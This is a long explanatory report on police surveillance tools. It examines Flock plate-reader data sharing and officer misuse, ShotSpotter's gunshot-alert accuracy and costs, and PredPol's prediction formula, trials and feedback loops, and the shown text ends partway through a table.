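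Police departments can easily lose track of what these settings allow. The police in Renton, Washington, had a list of 91 organisations that shared scans with them, but their searches covered up to 6,511 networks. Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for Massachusetts police chiefs, said in Security Management's *Clocking Flock* that some systems share widely by default. He said one chief hadn't known that his department had joined the nationwide lookup.

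Flock logs every search. Each month a force can download one report on its own officers' searches and another on outsiders' searches of its cameras. Both list the user, agency, time, plate and typed reason for the search. They omit the results, so a supervisor can see that somebody searched for a car 50 times, but not where the car was.

The reason an officer types in is often the only clue to why they searched, and many officers type almost nothing. In Norfolk, Virginia, the entries "cj", "stolen" and "inv" together made up nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

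### The Texas abortion search

On 9 May 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, typed "had an abortion, search for female" as his reason for searching the plate network. One of his two searches covered a week of scans from 17,684 cameras, and the other covered a month of scans from 83,345 cameras, including some in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal.

Sheriff Adam King said the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that his office wanted to get her to a hospital. The search found her car in Dallas, but his staff reached her two days later by other means, according to 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*. Flock said police were looking for a missing person, not a suspect.

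EFF later obtained the lead detective's sworn statement, which describes a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus" and doesn't mention a worried family. The woman's partner had called the police about two weeks after she took the pills. Deputies collected his evidence and asked prosecutors whether they could charge her, but the prosecutors said Texas law didn't allow it.

The sergeant wrote his account almost a month after the search, when it was already national news. He said colleagues had told him about a lot of blood, and he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. He may really have been worried. The woman later told deputies that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head, and prosecutors charged the partner over the assault. But the sergeant's account doesn't mention the abortion or explain the reason he entered for the search, and the detective's statement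 contradicts the claim that she was never under investigation.

Langley told Forbes that the case showed "everything's working as it should be". The public knows about the search only because the sergeant typed an honest reason. If he had typed "investigation", nobody reading the logs in Illinois or Washington would have had a reason to question it.

### Federal agents in local data

The Texas search led the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, to audit Flock. A 2023 Illinois law forbids sharing plate data with police investigating out-of-state abortions or undocumented immigrants. In August 2025, after sampling 12 local forces, his office found that US Customs and Border Protection could search Illinois cameras through a trial programme. His office said Flock's leadership hadn't known about the programme, according to Wednesday Journal's *State says Flock Safety broke the law*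 (2025).

Giannoulias ordered Flock to cut off the access. Flock admitted that its controls were too weak but denied breaking the law, which sets no specific penalty (Adams, 2025, *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*). Weeks later, Giannoulias's office found that police in Forest Park, Illinois, were also sharing plate data with the border agency, through a Motorola system (Citizen Newspaper Group, *Giannoulias’ Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*).

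The University of Washington researchers requested records from 48 agencies in Washington state and reviewed those they received, including logs. At least eight agencies appeared to have shared their scans directly with Border Patrol at some point in 2025. Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten police departments that hadn't explicitly authorised it. Two of these departments, Renton and Prosser, listed no organisations outside Washington state among those they shared with, so a chief who checked the list would have seen no sign of Border Patrol's access.

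Police in Renton, Auburn and Lakewood said they learned of the searches only when the researchers told them, according to Government Technology's *Feds Searched Security Systems at Washington Police Agencies*. Auburn and Lakewood were among the eight departments that appeared to have turned on direct sharing, so someone there may have approved it without the chief understanding what it meant.

Federal agents can also get data without an account by asking a local officer to run the search. In May 2025, someone at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office ran two searches covering 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Washington law bars local police from using their resources for civil immigration enforcement, and the researchers concluded that these searches almost certainly broke it.

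Flock's public position changed as these facts came out:

- In June 2025, Langley said that sharing was "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision."
- In August 2025, Langley (2025), in *Ensuring Local Compliance*, admitted that some of Flock's statements had been inaccurate. Flock had run trials with the border agency and with Homeland Security Investigations, another federal agency. He paused them and promised to label federal users clearly and keep them out of statewide and nationwide lookups.
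- In October 2025, Flock Safety's *Statement in Response to Recent Reports* (2025) disputed the Washington findings and said that Flock "never shares customer data without their knowledge or permission".

The October claim is hard to reconcile with the three police departments that didn't know. Flock could argue that an administrator gave permission by ticking a box or accepting a request. Atstupenas answers that "consent on paper is not the same as a decision in fact".

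### Officers who track people they know

In Braselton, Georgia, the police chief used Flock to track a former girlfriend who lived 15 miles from his office. She took her car to a mechanic three times to have it checked for a tracking device. He eventually told her he had used Flock, and she later learned from public records that he had searched for her and her teenage daughter about 600 times. State agents arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

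Her story opens The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (August 2026). The newspaper counted at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers. Of these cases, 46 involved Flock's system. In 26, investigators said the officers had spied on partners, former partners, those people's new partners or women they wanted to meet. The Post soon confirmed more than a dozen other cases.

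The Institute for Justice's database is broader because it also covers wrongful stops and breaches of sharing rules. It held just over 140 incidents at its launch on 12 August 2026 and 279 by early December. The total includes more than stalking cases, and some incidents are minor, such as officers looking up their own cars.

Officers who misuse the network usually search for the same plate repeatedly and enter a false reason. WSB-TV's *Affidavit* (2026) describes the case against an officer in Haines City, Florida, who was arrested in August. Police say he searched for his estranged wife's car 717 times between September 2024 and June 2026, including 280 times in one month, and gave reasons such as road rage, theft and drug possession. He said he wanted to know where his children were.

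Others allegedly borrowed a colleague's login or asked a colleague to run the search. A detective in Sumter County, Florida, attached unrelated case numbers to searches for her husband's former wife, according to investigators.

Many cases came to light by accident. The table gives examples, some of which courts have not yet decided. Audit Assistance, in the last row, is a Flock tool that flags unusual searches.

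| Who | Alleged searches | How the case came to light | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer, Haines City, Florida | 717 for his estranged wife | A Post reporter contacted her, and he then went to his supervisor | WSB-TV |
| Officer, Fort Pierce, Florida | Hundreds for his former girlfriend | A news outlet contacted the police | Institute for Justice |
| Deputy, Pinellas County, Florida | 300 for a woman he wanted to date | Reporters noticed odd patterns in the logs | Institute for Justice |
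| Deputy, Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | Thousands for his former fiancée | A reporter asked the sheriff's office | Institute for Justice |
| Officer, Little Rock, Arkansas | 28 in ten days for his former girlfriend | The police audited their own logs | Institute for Justice |
| Four officers and two other staff, Savannah, Georgia | More than 400 by one officer | Audit Assistance flagged the searches | Institute for Justice |

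Victims have also found searches of their plates through Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects the search logs some governments have released. In Milwaukee, an officer's nearly 180 searches were discovered only after the people he was tracking looked up their plates there, according to the Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*.

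### Why the counts are probably too low

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Post that about 40 cases were "an infinitesimally small number" among hundreds of thousands of officers. Flock has 140,000 active users, so 46 cases is about one for every 3,000 users. That rate includes only users who were caught, so it depends on whether anyone was checking for misuse.

Often nobody reviewed police searches of the network. Only 13 states require police to audit their officers' searches. In Washington state, the city of Sedro-Woolley told university researchers that it had never run either of Flock's reports on searches. Five other cities refused to release the logs of searches by outside agencies, arguing that the logs weren't public records because their staff had never reviewed them.

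The Institute for Justice lists seven employees of the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, who were fired or resigned over Flock searches in August and September 2026. At a rate of one case per 3,000 users, an office would need about 21,000 users to have seven cases. Misuse may be unusually common in Hall County, but the office may also just have checked more carefully than most.

The same caution applies to Georgia as a whole. The state accounted for 57 of the database's 170 incidents in late August, according to Jarrett (2026), in *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use*. Misusing plate reader data is a crime there, and several police forces had recently audited their logs, so states with fewer known cases don't necessarily have more honest officers.

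### What Flock changed in 2026

In April 2026, Flock introduced Audit Assistance, an optional tool that looks for patterns such as repeated searches for one car or searches by off-duty officers. About a quarter of agencies had switched it on when the Post asked. On 13 August, Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, put the share at over a third and announced that the tool would become compulsory.

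| Safeguard | What Flock will require by the end of 2026 | What police can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Audit Assistance | Every police customer must use it | What to do about a flagged search |
| Lockout | Flock suspends a user whose searches look abnormal | Whether to restore access after a review |
| Case codes | Officers must enter one for each search | Whether to skip the code in an emergency, which triggers a review |
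| Seven-day retention | Nothing, though it is now the default | How long to keep scans, within state law |
| Offence filters | Nothing | Whether to block outsiders' searches for some kinds of offence |
| Public page about the cameras | Nothing | Whether to publish one |

Existing customers keep their current retention periods unless they choose to change them. A new setting called Evidence Mode lets detectives keep particular scans for longer.

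Deleting plate scans after seven days would do little to stop an officer who wants to know where a former partner is today, but it would help more against searches of past movements. In the Texas case, it would have removed about three weeks of scans from the wider search.

The ACLU (2026) called the shorter default a possible step in the right direction, but warned that Evidence Mode could keep far more data than a case needs, depending on how Flock builds it. It criticized the filters more strongly because Flock had already tried to block forbidden searches in June 2025, but officers found they could type "investigation" or "hehehe" as the reason instead. Flock later replaced the free-text field with a menu, but officers can still choose a false reason.

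Case codes should work better, as long as a supervisor checks that the code belongs to a case involving that car. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told the Post that the codes would "make lying harder and detection easier" in a well-managed department. The Sumter County case shows what can happen without such a check.

EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) also calls the filters and lockouts easy to get around, and argues that police should need a judge's warrant to search a particular car's past scans. Police and Flock's investors reply that warrants would slow urgent searches. An emergency exception could meet much of that objection, though its use would need checking too.

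### Early results from the audits

The new tool has caught misuse in Georgia. Police in Savannah fired six employees after it flagged their searches (Rankin and Lauer, 2026, *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*). Police in Albany fired five officers, and the Bibb County sheriff credited the tool with exposing three deputies (Kantra, 2026, *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras*).

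The ACLU points out that no independent evaluator has tested the tool that flags improper searches, so it could be catching 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent. One test would be to compare a random sample of searches with the police's case files and see how many of the improper ones the tool had flagged.

A flagged search isn't always misuse. ABC News reported that the Hall County sheriff's office reviewed 758 searches and flagged 85 of them, or 11 percent, for a closer look. It then linked some of them to homicide investigations, stolen vehicles and arrest orders. At the same rate, Norfolk's 230,000 searches over two years would have produced about 35 flags a day. A force with one part-time auditor couldn't investigate that many, and the Institute for Justice says Norfolk's auditors are understaffed.

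Audits can also catch misuse by people who aren't officers. An IT employee with administrative access at the University of Georgia's police department ran 85 unauthorised searches about a theft at a private business and a hit-and-run involving his wife.

### Logins and equipment faults

A search log is useful only if it identifies the person who ran the search. In Louisville, Kentucky, a detective gave his Flock login to a federal drug agent. In Indianapolis, prosecutors say an officer used a colleague's login to search for his former wife more than 1,000 times. An officer in Akron, Ohio, kept searching while on leave and again while suspended, because nobody had closed his account.

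In August 2026, Flock began requiring all users to log in with more than a password. Before that, a stolen password could have been enough to search the network if the police force hadn't chosen to turn on this requirement. Flock also hired a security firm, Bishop Fox, to review its products, promised to publish a summary in September, and set up a way for outside researchers to report flaws.

These are sensible steps, but a review that the company commissions isn't the same as the independent testing that Flock has refused to allow.

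Faults can also cause plate readers to exceed legal limits. In Bangor, Maine, readers made by Leonardo kept scans beyond the state's 21-day limit, and the company's technicians couldn't fix the problem when they learned of it.

### Is misuse only the officer's fault?

Langley defends Flock by arguing that people make bad decisions and that the company can make sure they get caught. He told Forbes in 2025, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." Ulevitch credits Flock with exposing officers who would otherwise not have been caught.

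This is partly true. An officer who lies to track a former partner is responsible for it, and Flock's logs have provided evidence against many such officers. Officers also misused police databases before Flock existed. Investigators in Fort Pierce found that the officer had looked up the same plate in several other databases, according to WQCS's *Former Fort Pierce officer arrested after alleged misuse of license plate reader* (2026). Some offenders also used hidden cameras or GPS trackers, so removing Flock wouldn't have stopped all the stalking.

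But the log worked as a safeguard only when somebody read it. The Haines City searches allegedly went on for 22 months, and a basic check for repeated searches of one plate would have found them in the first weeks of heavy use. Flock had the data to run such a check for years before it offered one in April 2026. Police forces then caught offenders within months. Those cases are good evidence that the new tool works, but they also show that the log Flock had presented as a safeguard already held evidence of misuse that nobody had read.

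In an April 2026 talk, Langley weighed such misuse against the million or more investigations Flock says it helps with each year and called it "a trade-off that I can make". The women whom officers followed had no say in that trade-off and couldn't easily complain, since the person tracking them worked for the police and, in Braselton, ran the department.

In October 2026, Langley said that Flock had never dropped a customer over abuse, though it would "fire" one that knowingly broke the law (Constantin, 2026, *Flock's CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*). He reasonably asked whether two offenders among fifty officers should cost a whole department its cameras. Flock also has a commercial reason for leniency, because when a department leaves, all the others lose access to its scans. Flock could impose a milder penalty by letting a department use only its own cameras,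 and not other towns', until it shows that someone is reading its logs.

Even a police department that reads its search logs may need outside review. In Milwaukee, the internal affairs detective assigned to investigate a colleague's Flock searches now faces charges. Prosecutors say he had also used Flock to track people.

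## Gunshot detection: what the alerts lead to

Unlike a search of the plate network, which an officer decides to run, a gunshot alert is triggered by a noise. Officers may drive to an address where nobody has called for help, knowing only that something there sounded like gunfire.

### From a noise to a patrol car

ShotSpotter's software locates a sound mainly by comparing when it reached different sensors. Suppose sensors A and B stand 680 metres apart on a straight street, and someone fires a gun between them. Sound travels about 340 metres a second. If it reaches A one second before B, the gun was 340 metres closer to A:

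distance to A + distance to B = 680 metres

distance to B − distance to A = 340 metres

The shooter was therefore 170 metres from A and 510 metres from B. In a real neighbourhood the shooter could be anywhere, so one time difference gives a curve of possible positions. A third sensor adds a second curve, and the shot came from where the two cross. Echoes cause errors. If the sound reached B a tenth of a second late after bouncing off a building, the estimate in this example would move by 17 metres.

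The software also classifies the sound. An employee at the company's review centre then listens to it and confirms or overrules the software, usually within a minute. Police forces judged the sounds themselves until 2011, when the company opened the centre and its employees took over the task (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence*, 2024). In New York in June 2023, alerts took an average of 43 seconds to reach the police, who took another 50 seconds to send a car and three minutes to arrive.

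### From venture funding to the stock market

ShotSpotter started in California in 1996, and its early backers included the venture firms Lauder Partners and Claremont Creek Ventures. It raised about $31 million when it went public in June 2017, much less than Flock raised in its funding rounds.

ShotSpotter has cost between $65,000 and $90,000 per square mile a year, so cities usually cover only their most violent districts. Flock sells a rival product, Raven, to police forces that already rent its cameras. In October 2025, Flock was preparing to have its microphones detect "human distress" as well, according to *Flock's Gunshot Detection Microphones Will Start Listening for Human Voices* (Guariglia, 2025). A 2019 review by New York University's Policing Project, which ShotSpotter requested, found "relatively limited privacy risks" in ShotSpotter's system, but that finding doesn't apply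 to a product designed to pick up voices.

### What police find when they arrive

Reports from three cities show how often officers find evidence of gunfire after an alert. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covered every alert over 17 months. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) sampled eight months. *FY21*, an evaluation of ShotSpotter in St. Louis by Mares, Murphy and Maier, two of whom were from the city's police department, has the most recent data.

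| City and period | Number examined | What police found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 alerts | Evidence of a gun-related crime | 9 to 11 percent |
| New York, June 2023 | 940 alerts | A confirmed shooting | 13 percent |
| St. Louis, January 2021 to September 2025 | 50,371 incidents with an alert | A crime report at the first response | 6 percent |

Chicago's figure is a range because police recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts. In New York, the share of alerts confirmed as shootings ranged from 8 to 20 percent across the sampled months.

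The St. Louis evaluation shows how much the result depends on how hard police look. Officers carried out 16,729 follow-up investigations, mostly turning up shell casings and other ballistic evidence, and 22 percent of these succeeded. Mares and colleagues add this to the 6 percent from first responses and report that 28 percent of incidents yield evidence. But the two percentages have different denominators, because police did only one follow-up for every three incidents. The counts give a lower figure:

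(3,062 + 3,713) ÷ 50,371 = 13 percent

In the Dutchtown area, where police followed up almost every alert, the same calculation gives about 28 percent. That is a reasonable guess at what police would find if they always followed up, but it isn't what they found across the city.

At least 28 percent of alerts were caused by real gunfire, and the true share may be higher because gunfire doesn't always leave evidence that police can find. Revolvers don't eject casings, some shooters pick theirs up, and a single casing is hard to find in a dark alley. Residents' calls rarely lead to a crime report either. When people in the covered parts of St. Louis reported shots and there was no alert, police opened a crime report 6.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for alerts without a call. A call that leads to no report isn't necessarily a false alarm, and the same is true of an alert.

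When officers find nothing after an alert, they can't tell whether somebody fired a gun. Mares and colleagues say that the system produces few false alerts, but nobody knows what caused most of the alerts. Their claim that residents report only 10 to 20 percent of gunfire also treats alerts as real shots. If half the alerts were false, residents could be reporting twice that share.

An older study of Hampton and Newport News, Virginia, which used another vendor's system, avoided this problem. Piza and colleagues report that residents had called in about 18 percent of all alerts in one city and 24 percent in the other. Among alerts where police found physical evidence, residents had called in 39 and 43 percent. Residents evidently leave a lot of gunfire unreported, though less than one would estimate from all alerts.

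### Where 97 percent comes from

New York's gunshot alerts for June 2023 were 13 percent or 95 percent accurate, depending on how unconfirmed alerts are counted. Of the 940 alerts, police confirmed 122 as shootings, left 771 unconfirmed and marked 47 as unfounded, for example because somebody had set off firecrackers. The lower figure counts only confirmed shootings as accurate, while the higher one counts every alert that police did not mark as unfounded.

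ShotSpotter's advertised 97 percent accuracy rate is based on the errors that police customers report to the company, and an officer who finds nothing usually can't tell whether the alert was wrong. Flock's figure of fewer than nine errors per million alerts has the same flaw.

The company said the New York comptroller's audit focused on the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported. The police also objected that investigators sometimes confirm a shooting later, but the department does not record how often this happens.

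A better test would have independent experts listen to a random sample of recordings mixed with known gunshots and fireworks, without knowing which were which. The company would have to release audio it normally withholds to protect privacy.

### A target that false alerts help to meet

New York's contract requires ShotSpotter to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire. The police calculate its score like this:

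score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts for Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5. Its score was 105 ÷ 135, or 78 percent. If it had also sent 165 false alerts, its score would have been 270 ÷ 300, or 90 percent, and it would have met the target. There is no sign that the company deliberately sent false alerts to raise its score, but a reviewer who is unsure about a noise has a commercial reason to send the alert.

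The auditors estimated that police spent 427 hours on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts in June 2023, counting one officer per alert. The police answered that officers already on patrol handle these alerts, so the city pays no overtime.

New York City's comptroller recommended that the police evaluate ShotSpotter properly before renewing its contract. The police refused, saying that losing the system could endanger the public. The comptroller's office later declined to register an extension at $85,097 per square mile a year, saying the extension broke the city's purchasing rules, according to its *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

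### Faster responses, but little sign of fewer shootings

Piza and colleagues studied gunshot detection in Kansas City and Chicago, using data up to the end of 2019. They compared streets in the covered areas with a weighted mix of other streets with similar earlier trends.

In Kansas City, officers reached reported gunfire about two minutes sooner after a gunshot detection alert than after a call, but in Chicago they arrived only about ten seconds sooner. Police collected 30 percent more ballistic evidence in the area the system covered in Kansas City. In Chicago's covered area, they were 45 percent more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting.

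But shootings didn't fall in either city, and police were no more likely to solve them. In Chicago, gun violence was higher in the covered areas than in the comparison streets. The microphones are unlikely to have caused the difference, so the comparison streets were probably not a close enough match.

Other studies report mixed results. Dennis Mares, the lead author of the St. Louis evaluation, found that gun assaults in Cincinnati fell by 46 percent relative to a comparison area. His earlier work in St. Louis found no significant change in violent crime, while the new evaluation reports a promising early drop in gun assaults over only about six months. A study of Wilmington, Delaware, found that shootings rose and police solved fewer of them after the city linked its sensors to cameras.

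Several cities received fewer calls about gunshots after installing sensors, including 22 percent fewer in Kansas City. The number of people shot didn't fall, so some residents may have stopped calling because they expected the police to know already. Vendors could still present the drop in calls as a drop in gunfire.

The strongest argument for the system is that it can lead police to a wounded person when nobody has called 911. In New York's June 2023 sample, 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings had no matching 911 call, but the auditors didn't report how many of those 33 involved a victim. The contract cost about $22 million for three years, which works out to roughly $18,500 for each of the 33 shootings that month.

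The best direct evidence on survival comes from 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey. Police drove the victim to hospital in 36 percent of the cases that began with an alert, compared with 4 percent of those that began with a call. Victims in the alert cases were no less likely to die, but a sample this small could miss a small benefit. The University of Chicago Crime Lab estimated in 2024, with considerable uncertainty, that ShotSpotter might save about 85 lives a year in Chicago. The lab wasn't fully independent, because it had earlier helped the police set up the centres that used the alerts.

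New York's police say that a quicker response saves lives. The auditors found that officers arrived 1 minute 38 seconds sooner after an alert than after a 911 call. Public figures had implied a difference of five minutes. The police replied, fairly, that the auditors' comparison leaves out the time a witness takes to call. If a witness waited two minutes, the advantage measured from the shot would be nearly three minutes.

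Slower responses to other emergencies could cancel out some of that benefit. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* found that after Chicago turned its sensors off in September 2024, response times to the most urgent calls fell by an average of 4.2 minutes in areas that previously had sensors. Officers who no longer drove to unconfirmed alerts may have had more time for these calls, but changes in staffing or crime could also explain some of the improvement.

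### Changed classifications and the suit against Vice

ShotSpotter employees can change an alert after the company sends it. In 2016 a police officer in Rochester, New York, shot Silvon Simmons, and police accused him of firing first. ShotSpotter's system initially classified the sound as a helicopter. The company later changed this to gunfire and raised the number of shots to five, which fitted the police account. A ShotSpotter expert testified that the company had reclassified the sound at the request of its customer, the police. A jury acquitted Simmons of attempted murder, and a judge threw out his conviction for possessing a gun.

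In July 2021 Vice reported that the company's analysts often altered alerts at the request of police. One example was the case of Michael Williams, a Chicago man who spent almost a year in jail on a murder charge before prosecutors dropped it for lack of evidence. The software had labelled the sound in his case a firework, and a reviewer had changed the label to gunfire.

ShotSpotter sued Vice for defamation that October and asked for $300 million. It said that Vice had falsely accused it of conspiring with police to fabricate evidence, and that the location in Williams's case had never changed, only the street address attached to it. A Delaware judge dismissed the suit in June 2022.

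The company has a reasonable explanation for some changes to its alerts. A reviewer has less than a minute to judge a sound, while an analyst preparing evidence for a trial can spend hours on it and may well find a mistake. But an analyst who already knows the police theory may listen for sounds that fit it. The company could reduce this risk by having analysts finish their work before they learn what the police believe, and by giving the defence every earlier version of the alert.

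### Stops based on alerts

Chicago's inspector general linked 1,056 alerts to at least one recorded stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people after those alerts. They patted down at least one person in 825 of the 1,056 cases and recovered a gun in 152, or about one in seven. The true number of stops was probably higher, because officers often recorded them under another case number.

Alerts also affected how officers treated people when there had been no recent alert. The Chicago Office of Inspector General read a sample of 72 reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match an alert. In ten of them, officers cited the number of alerts in the area as a reason for stopping or searching someone. In one case, a man raised his middle finger at passing officers, who then noticed something heavy in his pocket. They wrote that the many alerts nearby made them think it might be a gun, but they found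 no weapon.

If some alerts are false, a noise on one day can become grounds for searching a different person weeks later. This mainly affects neighbourhoods with sensors. Mares and colleagues point out that those neighbourhoods also have the most victims of gun violence, so removing the sensors could deprive the same residents of a possible benefit.

Williams and another Chicago resident, Daniel Ortiz, sued the city in 2022 over its use of the alerts. The city has since settled and agreed that an alert alone can't justify stopping somebody. The settlement binds only Chicago. More than two years after it dropped ShotSpotter, the city was changing its plans for a new gunshot detection pilot, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*.

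Other cities have kept the system. Detroit's council voted 5 to 4 in June 2026 to renew its contract for $2.1 million (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). In New Bedford, Massachusetts, the sensors were still running that August although the contract had expired (Bianchi and Lennon, *ShotSpotter may not shut down in New Bedford after all*, 2026).

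## Predictive policing: the method, the trials and the feedback problem

Unlike a gunshot sensor, which detects a sound after it occurs, crime prediction software sends officers out before a crime has happened. If they find a quiet street, they can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or their presence deterred a crime.

Some predictive policing systems mark squares on a map where they predict crime, and officers drive past those squares more often. Others score named individuals, and officers may visit them at home. Start-ups mostly sold place prediction, while police forces usually compiled the lists of people themselves, sometimes with outside help.

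### The formula behind PredPol

The start-up PredPol borrowed its method from earthquake research. A large earthquake makes smaller ones nearby more likely for a while. Burglaries behave in a similar way, since thieves often return to a street where they have just succeeded. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, divided police districts into squares 150 metres across and calculated a crime rate for each one:

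λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the expected number of crimes per day in the square at time t.
- μ is the square's steady background rate, which the software estimates from the past 365 days.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier crime in the same square, and Σ adds up the effects of all of them.
- θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off.
- ω sets how fast the effect fades. On average, a follow-on crime comes 1/ω days after the first.

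In an invented example, a square has a background rate of 0.02 crimes a day, or one every 50 days, with θ set to 0.3 and ω to 0.1. Thieves broke into cars there 2 days ago and 10 days ago.

- Boost from the crime 2 days ago: 0.3 × 0.1 × e^(−0.2) = 0.025
- Boost from the crime 10 days ago: 0.3 × 0.1 × e^(−1) = 0.011
- Rate today: 0.02 + 0.025 + 0.011 = 0.056 crimes a day

That is nearly three times the background rate. If nothing else happens, the rate falls back to about 0.025 crimes a day within 20 days. Today the square can expect only 0.028 crimes in a 12-hour shift, so about 97 shifts in 100 would pass without one even if the formula were exactly right.

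The software ranked the squares and gave officers a map of the top 20. In one Los Angeles division, 97 percent of the squares on one day's map were also on the next day's, and 62 percent were still there a month later. The ranking evidently depended mostly on each square's steady background rate of crime, so the map often repeated what a year of crime records showed.

### What the trials measured

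Mohler and colleagues compared the software with crime analysts, the police staff who normally choose where to send patrols. In Kent, England, and in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the software and an analyst each picked 20 squares per shift. The researchers then counted the crimes in squares that officers had not been given, so patrols couldn't affect the results.

| Area | Share of crimes in the software's squares | Share in the analyst's squares | Share of land that the squares covered |
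|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.11% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.12% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.32% |

The software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analysts while flagging very little land. But these ratios compare shares of crimes predicted, so they are a poor measure of how often a flagged square had a crime. In Southwest, the software flagged about 4,680 squares (117 days × 2 shifts × 20 squares), and 46 crimes fell inside them, a precision of about 1 percent.

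A separate field trial tested whether the maps reduced crime. Over 510 days, officers in three Los Angeles divisions were randomly given either the software's map or the analyst's each day, without knowing that there were two kinds. On days with the software's map, there was about one fewer crime for every additional 1,000 minutes officers spent in the squares. At average patrol levels, that came to 4.3 fewer crimes a week in each division, or 7.4 percent. The estimate for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant.

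This doesn't establish that the software beat the analysts, because the gap between the two estimates is smaller than its standard error, a measure of how far chance alone could shift it. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) concede in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that the trial was too imprecise to show a difference. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluations, nevertheless presents the 7.4 percent as a statistically significant gain over the analysts' maps.

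The 7.4 percent figure has another weakness. The trial randomized which map officers received but not how long they spent in the squares, because they went there when they had time to spare. They would have had less spare time on days with many crimes, so crime and patrol time could move in opposite directions even if the patrols prevented nothing.

Mohler and Brantingham co-founded PredPol, and three of their co-authors sat on its advisory board. The other two authors worked for the police forces that ran the trials. The paper's acknowledgements disclose the company ties, but a council that heard the 7.4 percent figure in a sales pitch probably would not have read them.

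RAND, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated a trial that did not involve a vendor. In 2012 police in Shreveport, Louisiana, built their own model, which marked blocks it estimated had at least a 40 percent chance of a property crime in the next month. Three districts sent extra patrols to those blocks. Three similar districts used ordinary "hot spot" policing, sending extra patrols to places where crimes had recently clustered.

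In 2014, the RAND researchers reported no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with predictions. Six districts were too few to detect a modest effect, and commanders used the maps in different ways. In two of the prediction districts, property crime was 35 percent lower than in their comparison districts for the first four months. The gain disappeared after police cut the hours they put into the programme, so the hours may have mattered more than the maps. Shreveport's predicted blocks changed so little that police needed to run the model only once a month.

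Police in Plainfield, New Jersey, bought PredPol for $20,500 in the first year and $15,500 in the second. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with crime reports. It counted a prediction as right if somebody reported the predicted type of crime in the predicted square during the predicted shift. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5 percent, were right. For burglary, the rate was 0.1 percent.

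PredPol usually argued that patrols can prevent the crimes its software predicts. That can't explain the failed predictions in Plainfield, because the reporters left out the 129 squares that officers had visited, and police said they had never used the maps to direct patrols. Unreported crime explains some of the failures, since victims in the United States report fewer than half of violent and property crimes. The true success rate might therefore be about 1 percent.

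That would be close to the software's precision in Los Angeles, where Mohler and colleagues counted it as a success. The two results look contradictory mainly because they are answers to different questions.

| Study | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and Kent, hidden squares | Does the software catch more crimes than an analyst? | Yes, 1.4 to 2.2 times as many |
| Los Angeles, field trial | Does crime fall when officers spend time in the squares? | Probably, but the trial can't show that the software's map was better |
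| Shreveport | Do districts with predictions have less crime than districts with ordinary hot spot maps? | No evidence that they do |
| Plainfield | How often does a predicted crime happen in its square? | Less than once in 200 predictions |

Plainfield received about 80 predictions a day, but residents never reported more than 22 crimes of all types in one day. Most predictions therefore had to be wrong, however good the formula was. The company warned police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well where there was little crime, and Plainfield is half Elgin's size. The ranking might have been useful in a large city, but a small town like Plainfield gained little from it.

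### How two equal districts get unequal patrols

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out in its discussion of PredPol that an earthquake model works for earthquakes because seismographs are everywhere. Police, however, cover only some places, and they record more crime where they look.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models how a feedback loop can develop, using one officer and two districts. Each day the software sends the officer to a district chosen at random, in proportion to the number of crimes on record there. Any crime the officer finds is added to the record, but crimes in the other district are not.

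Suppose that districts A and B have exactly the same amount of crime, that each starts with one record, and that the officer finds a crime every day. Here is one possible run:

| Day | Records before (A, B) | Chance of going to A | Officer goes to | Records after (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 50% | A | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 67% | A | 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 1 | 75% | B | 3, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 2 | 60% | A | 4, 2 |
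| 5 | 4, 2 | 67% | A | 5, 2 |

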